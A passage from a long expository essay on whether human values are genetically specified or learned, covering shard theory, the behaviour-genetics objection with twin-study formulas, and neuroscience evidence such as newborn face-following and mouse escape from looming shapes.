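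Vanessa Kosoy wanted to replace the idea of direct specification with a formal measure. One reader proposed a different test, which doesn't depend on what counts as a direct mechanism. If a gene's only observable effect were to make its carriers think differently about seeking power, that would show that genes can control something as specific as attitudes to power, however indirectly. Pope replied that he and Turner were not defending a blank slate, and that they wanted to know how the genome "accomplishes the feats it clearly manages". They have a good reason to ask about mechanisms, since engineers might be able to copy them. But the reader's test is more useful for finding out how much of human values comes from evolution, and Turner's argument does not predict its result.

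### The weak version

The strong version of the claim, that innate circuits never access anything learned, is false if imprinting works as Cannell says. It is doubtful even on Byrnes's more modest account, in which a learned thought of cake can make a person salivate. Turner's title suggests this strong version, but his considered view is closer to a weak one. He allowed from the beginning that genes could influence values through the senses, and by October 2024 he put the chance of some more direct access at nearly one in three.

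The weak version of the argument is that genes can reach learned concepts only through signals with predictable locations, and through learning that ties concepts to those signals. The signals may come from the eyes, the skin or the older systems that regulate the body. None of the objections refutes this. Kulveit's bodily signals and Cannell's proxies both make this connection, and even the ten pictures of trees would have to pass through the visual system. Web Directions' *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarises a conversation in which the researcher Adam Marblestone uses Byrnes's theory to explain, along similar lines, how evolution could shape complicated desires.

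The weak version also predicts that values with a good sensory or bodily proxy will appear reliably wherever childhood is normal, and will go wrong when something imitates the proxy. A child's attachment to whoever feeds and holds it is one such value. Values without a good proxy should depend more on upbringing, or follow from other desires, as the fear of death may do.

The weak version does not completely rule out Yudkowsky's proposed inborn reward for discovering important truths. An innate circuit could reward any sudden fall in the brain's prediction errors, since it would only have to detect the size of the errors, not the concepts involved. Such a circuit would make people curious, but it would reward solving a crossword as readily as discovering the structure of DNA. People would have to learn from experience and from others which truths were important.

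## Shard theory: how simple rewards could produce many values, September 2022

If genes can influence learned concepts only through the senses and the body, a theory of human values has to explain how people get from liking sweet tastes and smiling faces to caring about friends, children and honesty. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an explanation in September 2022 in *The shard theory of human values*. The essay was the sixth in *Shard Theory*, a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). Turner's argument about the genome was the second.

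Pope and Turner believed that a few crude innate rewards shape many learned influences on decisions, each of which becomes active in particular situations. They called such an influence a shard. They denied that human values are a large and complicated set of genetically specified drives. Turner took the word "shard" from *Thou Art Godshatter*, where Yudkowsky wrote of a thousand shards of desire, which came from natural selection. Pope and Turner's shards come instead from a person's own history of rewards.

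### Three assumptions about the brain

1. Genes fix the broad layout of the cortex, but its local connections start out mostly random. Pope and Turner take this from Byrnes. Together with Turner's argument, it leads them to conclude that genes cannot hard-code most values.
2. The brain learns by prediction. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and corrects itself when it is wrong. This is how it builds its world model.
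3. The brain learns by reinforcement. When an innate circuit releases reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, so that they are more likely to recur in similar situations. Working out which ones to strengthen is known as credit assignment.

A coauthor later wrote that the mechanism could work without the assumption about random connections, but that if the assumption were false, he would start to wonder what other complicated ways of shaping values evolution had found.

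Pope described the assumption more cautiously in a 2023 interview with Filan for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that genes give the cortex structure at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour. Genes specify some circuits exactly, such as those that keep the heart beating, and he guessed that flinching from pain is innate too. He also thought infants have an inborn tendency to look at faces.

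Filan asked why anyone should believe these assumptions. Pope pointed to Byrnes's series and to the success of artificial networks that learn by prediction with some reinforcement added. Filan replied that this success is evidence about the brain only for someone who already thinks the two are alike. Pope cited studies that compared recordings from the brain's language areas with the internal activity of language models processing the same text. A simple mathematical conversion of the model's activity predicted the recordings much better for a trained model than for an untrained one. These results suggest that brains and language models represent text in similar ways, but they do not show how values form in either.

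### A baby and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner illustrate the mechanism with a baby who comes to value juice. They speculate that the genome builds a circuit that releases reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar.

1. The baby picks up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. The sugar triggers reward, and her brain strengthens the activity that led to it. She becomes more likely to pick up juice that is within easy reach.
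2. She has no model of the room yet, so she learns only simple reflexes. If a pouch appears in the centre of her view, her arm moves towards it. Juice behind her has no effect on what she does.
3. Meanwhile, learning by prediction gives her a rough world model, which can represent juice that she cannot see. One day she happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens turning round in situations where she believes there is juice behind her.
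4. After many such episodes, she has a whole group of learned responses that steer her towards juice, each in different circumstances. This group is her juice shard.
5. She has also learned to predict the results of her own movements. Using these predictions to choose a movement often leads to reward, so reinforcement gradually produces a crude ability to plan.

Several shards can be active at once, and a baby who kept turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back again would reach neither. Pope and Turner say that shards "bid" for plans, meaning that each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. They give no formula, but a weighted sum conveys the idea:

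support for a plan = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Here aᵢ is how active a shard is now, and bᵢ is how strongly it favours the plan, with negative values if the shard counts against the plan. Suppose a shopper's sweets shard has an activity of 0.9 in front of the sweets and 0.2 at the supermarket door, while their health shard has an activity of 0.5 in both places. For the plan of buying sweets, let b be 1 for the sweets shard and −1 for the health shard. The total is then 0.4 in front of the sweets and −0.3 at the door. The shopper would buy sweets if they were in front of them, but at the door would prefer a route that avoids them. Pope and Turner give the example of a person who avoids the sweets aisle for this reason.

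Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, suggests that a simple innate circuit could assign credit by strengthening everything that was active in the 30 seconds before a reward, unless it was also active just before those 30 seconds. This rule would strengthen useless fidgets along with useful movements, but most fidgets would not develop further because they would not regularly lead to reward.

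### Why people do not simply want reward

Pope and Turner argue that the baby would not end up valuing the activation of her reward circuit, even though that is what all her learning has in common. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, and those were about juice pouches and where to find them. She never chose an action because she expected it to activate the circuit, so that way of choosing was not reinforced.

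They use this to explain why most people do not want to stimulate their own reward centre with an electrode, which alignment writers call wireheading. If the child grows up and considers a wire that would activate her sugar circuit directly, she will correctly predict that she would drink less juice afterwards, so her juice shard counts against the plan. Udell explains in the same way why so few people take heroin despite knowing how rewarding it is. They foresee that the drug would strengthen a desire for more of it at the expense of everything else they care about.

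*Shard theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) describes rats with electrodes in their reward pathways that pressed a lever for stimulation until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water even when close to death. This is compatible with shard theory, because the rats could not foresee what the lever would do to them, and once they had pressed it, the reward strengthened pressing. The theory therefore predicts that people will be reluctant to try the electrode, but not that they will be able to stop.

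A reader of Udell's overview objected that other theories explain why people avoid heroin just as well. Anyone who cares about something other than reward has a reason to avoid a drug that would make them stop caring about it, however their brain stores their values. The objection seems right. The heroin example counts against the view that people want reward itself, but it does not show that they have shards.

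### Children, friends and authority

Pope and Turner apply the same mechanism to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a passer-by can save a drowning child but would ruin a pair of shoes. Most people would save the child, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that one innate circuit releases reward at the sight of a smile, and that another draws attention to large eyes. When an adult helps a lost child find its parents, the child smiles, and the reward strengthens the adult's tendency to help. Since smiles go with both happiness and safety, the adult comes to care about both. Most of these rewards came from face-to-face meetings, so the resulting shard is most active when a child is in view.

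Pope and Turner use the same reasoning to explain why people do not offer ten times as much money to save ten times as many children. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the centre where Turner worked, applies shard theory to friendship. A friend's smile brings reward, which strengthens the decision to meet or tell a joke, and the resulting shard has most influence when the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner also discuss Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. They attribute this obedience to shards that formed around parents and teachers, but do not claim they could have predicted how many would obey.

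The smile detector is hypothetical, and one reader asked whether an adult who lacked it would fail to care about children. Blind people care about others without ever seeing a smile, so smiles cannot be the only starting point. Pope told Filan that blind and sighted people have almost the same values, even though evolution probably did nothing to prepare the brain for blindness. He concluded that people can learn morality surprisingly easily from very different experiences. But as with Turner's argument from blindness, innate responses to voices and touch could also explain the similarity.

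Other social feelings have no obvious starting point. Pope and Turner mention someone who sends a drunken text and is embarrassed later. The embarrassment seems to act as a punishment, but genes cannot contain a detector for embarrassing texts, and Pope and Turner write that they "don't really understand how that works yet". When a reader asked how the theory explains jealousy, the reply was "I don't know", followed by a guess that people might pick it up from their culture or from the experience of being left alone.

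### What the theory takes from Byrnes

One reader described shard theory as "mostly a sexy name" for Byrnes's picture of drives in the brain. One author agreed that the theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes, and knew of no neuroscience on which they disagreed. He thought shard theory differed mainly in emphasis, saying more about conflicts and bargains between shards, the origin of biases, and moral reflection. He also expected it to apply to AI systems.

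Shard theory's supporters disagree about how far to take the idea of bargaining. Udell thinks large shards can plan and negotiate. His example is a person who turns down a prestigious law school because studying there would strengthen a selfish streak, which the person's other shards oppose. Pope and Turner do not regard shards as separate agents with their own models of the world. They estimate that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

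Biologists had already described something like bidding in animals. A reader pointed out that in the lamprey, a primitive fish, different parts of the forebrain produce different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing. According to Guyenet's *The Hungry Brain*, these regions send competing signals to the striatum, part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia block all the behaviours by default. The striatum selects the strongest signal, and the basal ganglia then unblock that behaviour. This supports the idea that influences on behaviour compete, but the lamprey's behaviours may well be largely innate, so competition alone does not show that the influences are learned.

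Pope again relies on Byrnes to explain an experiment whose outcome a simple theory of reinforcement predicts incorrectly. As Pope described it to Filan, experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a substance that imitates the effects of extreme salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salty water out of it, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

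Past rewards could only have taught the rats to avoid the sprayer. In Pope's explanation, the rats have a learned predictor like the one in Byrnes's account of cake, but it predicts salt and becomes active when a rat thinks of the sprayer. When the body lacks salt, innate circuitry makes whatever activates the predictor attractive, so the rat does not have to discover by trial and error that salt cures a deprivation that could kill it. The explanation is plausible, but it gives genes more control than the juice example suggests, since they can reverse an animal's desire for a learned object without new learning.

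### Values or desires

Pope and Turner define a value as any context-dependent influence on decisions. By this definition a liking for doughnuts is a value, though they admit that most people would not list it as one. In the discussion of Udell's overview, Byrnes objected to this use of the word and suggested "desires" or "preferences" instead. A defender of the theory gave the example of a value against taking COVID tests, which somebody might acquire after testing positive and having to isolate alone. The defender accepted that such a broad definition was "a real cost". Someone replied that they would call the feeling about tests an aversion.

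Another participant distinguished four things that "human values" might mean:

- what all human beings care about
- an ethical consensus among some group of people
- the principles a particular person would endorse in words
- whatever in a particular person's brain makes that person value things, whether or not the person approves of it

The participant thought shard theorists usually mean the last of these. One reader of the essay said philosophers would call this "desire", because people can believe something is good without feeling moved to bring it about. One author replied that motivation is what matters for alignment, since an AI that believed human flourishing was good but did nothing to promote it would be a failure.

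This is a good reason to study desires, but it makes the claim that people learn their values weaker than it sounds. Nobody in the debate thinks that genes contain a desire for doughnuts or a dread of COVID tests. Yudkowsky's argument concerned things people care about for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge. To show that the variety of these values comes mainly from experience, shard theory would have to explain how reward produces one of them in as much detail as it explains the desire for juice.

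In his interview, Pope partly distinguished values from other desires. He said that values affect which plans come to mind, as well as how people compare them. Someone who wants to get a person's mother out of a burning building will think first of firefighters carrying her out, and will probably never consider an explosion that throws out her body, as in Yudkowsky's story about wishes. Filan pointed out that habit and convenience also affect what comes to mind. Pope answered that people tend to reserve the word "values" for influences that they and those around them endorse. He contrasted a good person, who wants to stay good, with a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript but has no particular wish to stay that way.

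Udell speculates about where such endorsement comes from. He describes moral reflection as a search for a single rule that satisfies each of a person's main shards in the situations where that shard is active. Philosophers do something similar when they test a principle against their intuitions about particular cases. However, the rule does not settle unfamiliar cases, because no shard is active in them.

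### Prediction or redescription

A theory that allows any value to arise from a suitable history is difficult to test. Pope and Turner tried to show that theirs has limits. They argued that it counts against a hypothetical claim that people become timid around sunflowers, because nothing in a normal life would reinforce such timidity. A reader then suggested a history that might, in which sunflowers had come to stand for nature. Shard theory's supporters also gave a more convincing example: people obey men in lab coats because they have been rewarded for obeying similar figures, and a shard theorist would be surprised if they became equally deferential around chihuahuas, though most other theories of learning would predict the same.

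When one reader asked for a prediction that could prove the theory wrong, the reply was that it would be best to test the theory's assumptions. If the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolved modularity were broadly true, shards could not be most of the explanation. According to the reply, different histories can produce very different sets of values, so the theory rules out few of them. Another reader compared the brain to AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go. This reader pointed out that a network trained by prediction and reward would depend on context anyway, and asked what the idea of shards adds. The question is hard to answer because nobody has said how to find a shard in a brain or count the neurons in it.

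Udell promised experiments with predictions stated in advance, but also wrote that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out". He named one problem that might refute shard theory. People seem to get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. Under shard theory, however, an innate circuit assigns credit to past actions, and it has no access to the person's improved understanding.

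ErisApprentice compared the theory with the psychology of learning and found that it fits conditioning, in which animals and people learn to associate things with reward. In a 2016 experiment, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money later caught their attention automatically, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Pope and Turner would expect something close to this, since past reward changed what people responded to.

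But conditioning is only one kind of learning. ErisApprentice argues that the theory neglects the top-down influence of conscious goals and beliefs on attention and action. A person may reach for a juice box by reflex, then remember that it belongs to a colleague and stop. Children also imitate others from infancy, and ErisApprentice thinks that most of the concepts in people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. Pope and Turner's theory includes planning and a world model, so it can explain how a child learns from others that a career in medicine exists. It explains much less about how hearing other people praise that career makes the child want it.

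ErisApprentice also observes that a dog would not acquire human values even if it had the same experiences as a person. This counts against the claim, in the AI researcher Lawrence Chan's summary of the theory, that the structure of the brain matters relatively little to the values it learns. It means that experience alone cannot explain the values people have in common, but it does not refute the theory as a whole, because dogs may also have different innate rewards.

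Shard theorists agreed when a reader suggested that they believed in one simple learning process plus a set of evolutionary nudges towards things like friendship, eating when hungry and avoiding disgusting things. On this view, people should share values where they share both the nudges and the relevant experiences. *Broad picture of human values* tries to reconcile shard theory with the impression that people in all cultures want the same thing at some deep level, which it describes as a kind of flourishing. Predicting which values people share would require a list of the nudges, which Pope and Turner do not have.

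Pope's examples suggest the list of innate responses may be long. He told Filan that his first guess about any trait would be that genes and environment each account for about half of the differences between people. Filan asked how rewards for sugar and smiles could make some people more religious than others. Pope suggested that innate circuits might detect the overall pattern of brain activity that accompanies awe, and that genes might make awe more rewarding for some people than others. He thought similar circuits could detect anger. If awe and anger also trigger innate responses, as sugar, salt, pain and faces do, the reward system begins to resemble the long list of inborn drives in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

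## The objection from behaviour genetics, October 2022 to 2025

Pope had already given the figure of one half in October 2022, in reply to Geoffrey Miller, who took shard theory for a new version of the blank slate. Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* argued that the theory conflicts with decades of findings in behaviour genetics, which studies how far differences in people's behaviour are associated with differences in their genes.

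Miller objected to the idea that everybody inherits the same few crude rewards, because differences between people's values would then have to come from family, culture and the media. He did not think Pope and Turner saw the newborn mind as empty, and he noted that even the strictest behaviourists of the 1920s accepted that some rewards are innate.

### Miller's evidence

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population and environment, that is associated with genetic variation. It runs from 0 to 1. According to Miller, every behavioural trait that varies between people and can be measured reliably has turned out to be heritable to some degree, including abstract political, religious and moral values. The broadest review he cites, by Polderman and colleagues (2015), pooled 2,748 twin papers covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average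 heritability of 0.49. That average includes heart function and psychiatric diagnoses as well as social values, so it is not an estimate for values alone. Another 2015 review, covering 134 studies, is more relevant because it put the heritability of the five main personality traits at about 0.4. Miller argues that these traits are partly values, since extraverts, for example, find company more rewarding than other people do.

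The same research finds that growing up in one home rather than another has little lasting effect on most traits. Miller added that heritability often rises as children grow up. He argued that heritability should fall if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest. He also cited brain scans that show genetic influence throughout the cortex, including its long-range connections and the myelin that insulates its nerve fibres. Behaviour is heritable in other animals too. A 2019 review of 476 estimates found an average heritability of 0.24, with a positive figure for every type of behaviour, from foraging to parenting.

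The theory that parents and teachers instil most values would have predicted very little of this. The evidence may also count against Pope and Turner, depending on what heritability measures.

### Two feet and red hair

As a formula,

heritability = variation that goes with genes ÷ total variation

Genes cause nearly every human to develop two feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero. Suppose that one person in a thousand loses a foot in an accident, and one in a hundred thousand lacks a foot because of a genetic condition. Nearly all the variation then comes from accidents, and the heritability is about 1 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives a simpler definition, that children resemble their parents in a heritable trait more than they resemble a random member of the population. Having two feet is barely heritable by this definition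 too, because a child with two feet shares the trait with almost everyone.

A trait can also be highly heritable without any gene being *for* it in the ordinary sense. Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025) repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children. The children grow up with low test scores, so the genes for red hair correlate with low scores and look like genes for intelligence. In *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* (2024), the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer makes a similar point about a headline that called genetics a big reason why divorce runs in families. He writes that the word "heritable" wrongly suggests that genes somehow program the behaviour. Twin studies have found heritability in credit card debt and in a liking for jazz, science fiction films and hybrid cars,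 though nobody thinks that natural selection prepared people for hybrid cars. Miller himself co-wrote a twin study on talking and texting by phone.

Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, conclude that we can learn nothing about what causes a trait from its heritability, and that measuring heritability is rarely of any value. This goes too far, because if a sound study finds a heritability well above zero, genes must affect the trait by some causal route, however indirect. And if growing up together makes people no more alike, the ordinary differences between homes cannot matter much. Both findings constrain any theory of learned values.

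Twin studies are less relevant to the drives in Yudkowsky's argument, which are supposed to be common to all humans. Tooby and Cosmides argued that complex mental machinery must be much the same in everyone. If they are right, the basic design of an inborn drive such as parental love should vary about as little as the number of feet people have, and its heritability could be near zero even though genes specify it completely. One reader replied that selection has kept the number of feet unusually constant, while values vary a great deal. That is true, but twin studies measure only this variation.

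### From pairs of twins to a percentage

Twin studies rely on the fact that identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. The standard model divides the variation in a trait into a share A for genes, whose effects it assumes simply add up, a share C for the home that siblings have in common, and a share E for everything else, including errors of measurement. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

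r₁ = A + C

r₂ = A/2 + C

and therefore

A = 2(r₁ − r₂)

C = 2r₂ − r₁

For example, correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 give an A of 0.5 and a C of zero, which is close to what researchers usually find for adults in rich countries.

The best-known objection is that parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, so that A includes some effects of upbringing. *Five Battles* explains that this is a flaw only if parents do it because they know the twins are identical. If a strong-willed child makes its parents stricter, any lasting effects of that strictness begin with the child's genes and belong in A. Researchers have also studied twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical, and Turkheimer says the results generally support the method. Bouchard and colleagues (1990) avoided the problem by comparing identical twins raised apart with those raised together, and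 found that the pairs in both groups were about equally similar in personality.

The assumption that genetic effects add up is less safe. In one large study of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49 and ordinary siblings at only 0.07 to 0.14. Putting the midpoints into the formulas gives an A of 0.70 and a C of −0.25. Both values are impossible, because genes cannot explain more than all of the similarity between identical twins, and a share of variation cannot be negative.

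Byrnes thinks that combinations of genes explain such results. Fraternal twins share half of their variants but only about a quarter of their *pairs* of variants. If neuroticism depended entirely on pairs, the correlation between siblings should be a quarter of 0.455, or about 0.11, which is what the study found. His example is sports injuries, which might require both a taste for thrills and fragile bones. The genes for these two traits don't interact inside cells, but their effects multiply in a person who has both.

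### Politics, religion and personal values

The family influences some values more than others. Byrnes cites Hatemi and McDermott (2012), who found that the home strongly affects which political party people identify with, but not whether they are liberal or conservative overall. Eaves and colleagues (1990) found that the home also strongly affects religious affiliation. Children tend to adopt the party or religion of the people around them, and may keep it for life. A large party or church can include people with many temperaments, and genes have more influence on where people end up within it.

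Twin studies usually take place within one country, so they leave out most of the effect of culture. Miller described the shared environment as including everything that children of the same household and culture have in common. A reader pointed out that this is a mistake, because a culture shared by everyone in a population shifts the average and adds nothing to the differences between them. American opinion on gay marriage, for example, changed enormously within a few decades, much too fast for genes to be responsible, even though attitudes to it could have been heritable throughout. Adoption studies have a similar limit, since they mostly compare ordinary homes and cannot rule out large effects from severe neglect or from a kind of upbringing that hardly anyone has tried.

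The surveys also use "values" in a narrower sense than Pope and Turner, for whom a value is any influence on decisions that depends on context. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* gives the usual definition in psychology, in which values are broad goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life. The leading theory, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten basic values. Respondents rate items such as equality, pleasure and obedience as guiding principles. Twins may give similar answers to such questions and still want different things in a particular situation, such as when choosing sweets.

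Studies that read DNA directly have found much smaller effects than twin studies. They measure very many one-letter differences in each person's genome, estimate how strongly each correlates with a trait, and add the estimates up into a polygenic score. According to Turkheimer's figures, quoted in *Five Battles*, the score for height explains 34 per cent of the variation between unrelated people, and 28 per cent after researchers control for the parents' DNA. The same control reduces the share for years of education from 13 per cent to 3, which suggests that much of the education score reflects the homes that educated parents provide. Scores for personality and depression explain less than 5 per cent.

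Byrnes attributes most of the gap for personality to combinations of genes. If a thousand variants affect thrill-seeking and another thousand affect bones, a million pairs of variants affect injuries, each far too weakly for any study to detect. His explanation fits the neuroticism figures, but he has not tested it against a list of values. In October 2022 Miller agreed with a reader that there was still no very good genomic study of political, religious or moral values. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* used a genetic score and Schwartz's survey of 56 values, but it included only 81 students, far too few for precise estimates. Some studies of education have more than a million participants. Almost all the evidence that values in particular are heritable therefore comes from twins and adopted children.

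### Heritable without being hard-coded

Pope told Miller that shard theory is about the mechanisms by which genes influence values. He said it does not predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. This answer removes the contradiction, but it also means no ordinary twin-study result could support the theory.

Turner replied that mathematical skill seems to be heritable, although our ancestors weren't selected for doing mathematics and genes presumably don't specify a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how fast certain areas of cortex learn, or how their neurons first connect, and most people may end up using those areas for mathematics. He expected the heritability of biases to have similar explanations. Jacob Cannell likewise suggested that stronger innate curiosity and later puberty could explain much of the variation in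 scientific ability.

Genes can also act through the environments people choose or help create. Someone who is small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people and may learn to be more anxious in general. One reader concluded that if a person's environment is partly heritable, and the environment shapes values, then shard theory itself implies that values are heritable.

The evidence from brain scans can be answered similarly. Byrnes and Turner claim only that the cortex's local connections have to be learned, and scans of whole regions or of myelin cannot show whether a newborn's cortex has a circuit for recognising dogs. Miller also cited a map of gene activity in which more than 80 per cent of genes are active somewhere in the brain. This is weak evidence about values, because brain cells need many of the same genes as other cells to stay alive.

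These replies succeed as a defence of learning, but they involve conceding that people do not all start with the same reward system. Byrnes accepted this. He found Miller's essay odd because he already considered twin studies convincing and often brought them up in conversation.

### Why genes might matter more with age

The best evidence that heritability rises with age concerns intelligence. A 2014 review put the heritability of intelligence at about 20 per cent in infancy and 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller also cites a study in which the heritability of helpful and considerate behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. But the review he relies on for personality, which covers 24 studies and 21,057 pairs of siblings, found that heritability falls slightly with age, while the genetic influences become more stable. So the evidence does not establish a general rise for the traits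 closest to values.

Byrnes thinks a learning theory should predict it where it does occur. His example is Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. In her sheltered childhood she never hears an argument for them, so she is not yet an authoritarian. As an adult she meets more people, reads more and moves about, so she is much more likely to come across them. If many people go through this process, those with similar innate rewards will gradually become more alike, wherever they began. Byrnes admits that he does not know what kind of reward could favour authoritarianism.

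*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* develops the argument by contrasting two ideas of learning. In the first, children acquire habits of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the second, people continue to learn and settle into whatever their own reward function favours in their present circumstances. Childhood accents and some phobias fit the first idea, but the finding that parents have little lasting effect on their children fits the second much better.

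Byrnes also explains why parents have so little control even over a young child. A parent can praise obedience a few times a day, often without knowing what the child was thinking, and the child may not enjoy the praise. If the child finds defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves, its brain can reward them thousands of times a day, each time as the thought occurs. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows how a brain can learn its values without learning the ones its parents intend.

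People can only settle into a way of life they come across. Someone who grew up in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana, is far more likely to live there than the average American, whose chance is about one in 100,000. A reader of *Within-Lifetime RL* argued that the range of possible lives is so large that exploring it could take longer than a lifetime, so early experience may have permanent effects after all. Byrnes accepts this for unusual hobbies and careers. He thinks it matters less for honesty or vanity, because everyone has tried both by adulthood.

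The rise in heritability with age is evidence against a theory on which childhood fixes values permanently. It does not favour Byrnes over Miller, because innate mechanisms that mature late would also produce it. Both men accept that such mechanisms exist, since sexual desire increases at puberty without being learned.

### Experience that evolution could rely on

Miller's deeper objection does not depend on heritability, but his first version of it misread Turner. He took Turner to be claiming that evolution would have to scan an adult brain and copy its design back into the genome, and replied that by this reasoning spines and retinas could not have evolved either. A reader pointed out that Turner was asking how a growing brain comes to avoid death, not whether selection can favour animals that avoid it. Babies, for example, are born with a blink reflex but not with a desire for dollar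 bills.

Miller replied that humans don't understand the developmental recipe for even a finger, so our failure to imagine one for the fear of death does not show that none exists. Animals respond to predators, mates and offspring in the ways selection would favour, and he inferred from this that the details of brain development cannot be much of an obstacle. Turner answered with imaginary frogs that learn to recognise a deadly undercurrent which none of their senses can directly detect. Selection might be unable to make the frogs fear the undercurrent, and biologists might never notice this failure because they would see the many dangers that frogs do avoid. The example is a fair warning against counting only evolution's successes, but it does not show that such failures are common.

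The stronger form of the objection comes from Tooby and Cosmides, who had argued since the late 1980s that genes need not supply information that the world reliably supplies. Miller made this point with his comparison to lungs, which need air to grow but do not learn their structure from it. He added that selection adapts genes to gravity and air, which do not adapt in turn to help animals grow. So when a brain develops properly only with a certain experience, the result can still be an adaptation.

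Miller's practical worry was that once people call a trait learned, they stop asking what it is for. He thought, for example, that researchers who assumed culture teaches jealousy had overlooked the different functions of jealousy over sex and jealousy over resources, and how jealousy differs between men and women.

Fear of snakes shows how learning and selection can work together. A reader of *Five Battles* described research suggesting that people have no inborn fear of snakes, only an inborn tendency to notice them. Someone who keeps noticing snakes has more chances to learn to fear them. If the tendency varies between people for genetic reasons, the phobia will be heritable, even if each sufferer can trace it to a childhood event.

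Miller is right that "learned" and "evolved" are not opposites, but the lung analogy has a limit. Any good learner that lives among falling objects will come to expect them to fall, with or without selection for that belief. To show that a learned value is an adaptation, one has to show that learning is biased towards it. Miller's example of food poisoning shows such a bias. Animals learn to avoid a food more readily if sickness follows minutes or hours later than if it follows at once. A learner without this bias should do the reverse, because events close together in time are easier to connect. Few of the values in this debate have comparable evidence.

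### What the evidence rules out

One version of the learned-values claim holds that children start with the same rewards and then get lasting values from parents and teachers, so that adults within a society differ mainly because their homes did. The twin and adoption studies contradict this for personality and general political outlook, at least within the range of ordinary homes in rich countries. It remains roughly true of religious affiliation and party loyalty.

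A second version is that innate rewards guide how people learn their values, and that these rewards differ from person to person and change with age. Byrnes held this view before Miller wrote, and Pope and Turner accepted it when asked. The heritability figures are consistent with it, but they don't show whether the innate rewards are few and crude, as Pope and Turner wrote, or many and intricate, as Miller believes. Small inherited differences in either a dozen rewards or a thousand could make every value in a survey heritable.

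## What brain research shows about the division, 1991 to 2026

Brain experiments provide more direct evidence than twin studies about how much innate machinery there is and where it is. If Byrnes is right, the hypothalamus and brainstem should contain detailed circuits that work without training, while the cortex should do nothing useful until it has learned. Researchers have found many such circuits in the mouse hypothalamus and brainstem. The evidence about the cortex mostly concerns vision and movement, and some of it can be interpreted as either supporting or contradicting his view.

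### Newborn babies

A baby less than an hour old will turn its head and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow the same features scrambled. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991) with two mechanisms. One is innate and directs the baby's gaze towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. The other learns what people look like from what the baby sees, and does not affect where the baby looks until about two months of age. Johnson and other colleagues had already explained imprinting in chicks with a similar pair of mechanisms.

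Morton and Johnson thought the innate mechanism was probably subcortical, because a newborn's visual cortex is so immature, but the experiments measured where babies looked, not their brain activity. Morton and Johnson's division is close to the one Byrnes drew 31 years later, and the face-like layout is a good example of what Cannell calls a proxy. The innate preference may not be for faces, since later studies found that newborns also favour other patterns with more detail in the top half. This makes little difference in practice, because most of the top-heavy things that come close to a newborn are faces, so even a crude preference would give the learning mechanism the right examples.

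Psychologists have credited young infants with innate knowledge of objects, numbers and other people's minds, based on where they look or reach. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph objected to this in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), a review of research on humans and other mammals. They argue that other parts of the brain control the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and that the cortex takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Where a newborn looks is therefore poor evidence of innate knowledge in the cortex.

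This removes one common argument against Byrnes, but it is not direct evidence for his view, because a cortex that cannot yet move the eyes might still recognise what they see.

### A dark shape overhead

The clearest example of an innate response to something seen comes from mice. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put each mouse in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner. After ten minutes of plain grey, a black disc appeared above the mouse and grew from 2 to 20 degrees across in a quarter of a second, like a diving bird. The expansion repeated 15 times. Most of the ten mice in the basic test ran for the shelter, and the others froze. Three began to run before the disc reached its full size.

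The mice responded to quite specific features. None of them fled within a second from a white disc or from a disc that darkened without growing. A black disc under a transparent floor had no effect. Direction also mattered. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped in 42 of 56 trials when the shape loomed overhead, but in only 36 of 68 when it loomed from the side, and they reacted more slowly to shapes from the side.

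Yilmaz and Meister used adult mice that had never seen the disc but had been seeing other things for at least eight weeks, so the experiment does not rule out a need for some visual experience. Mice from a colony at Harvard always fled, while some of those at the California Institute of Technology froze, perhaps because of differences in housing. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* describes similar variation among 58 male mice, some of which fled and then froze while others froze at once.

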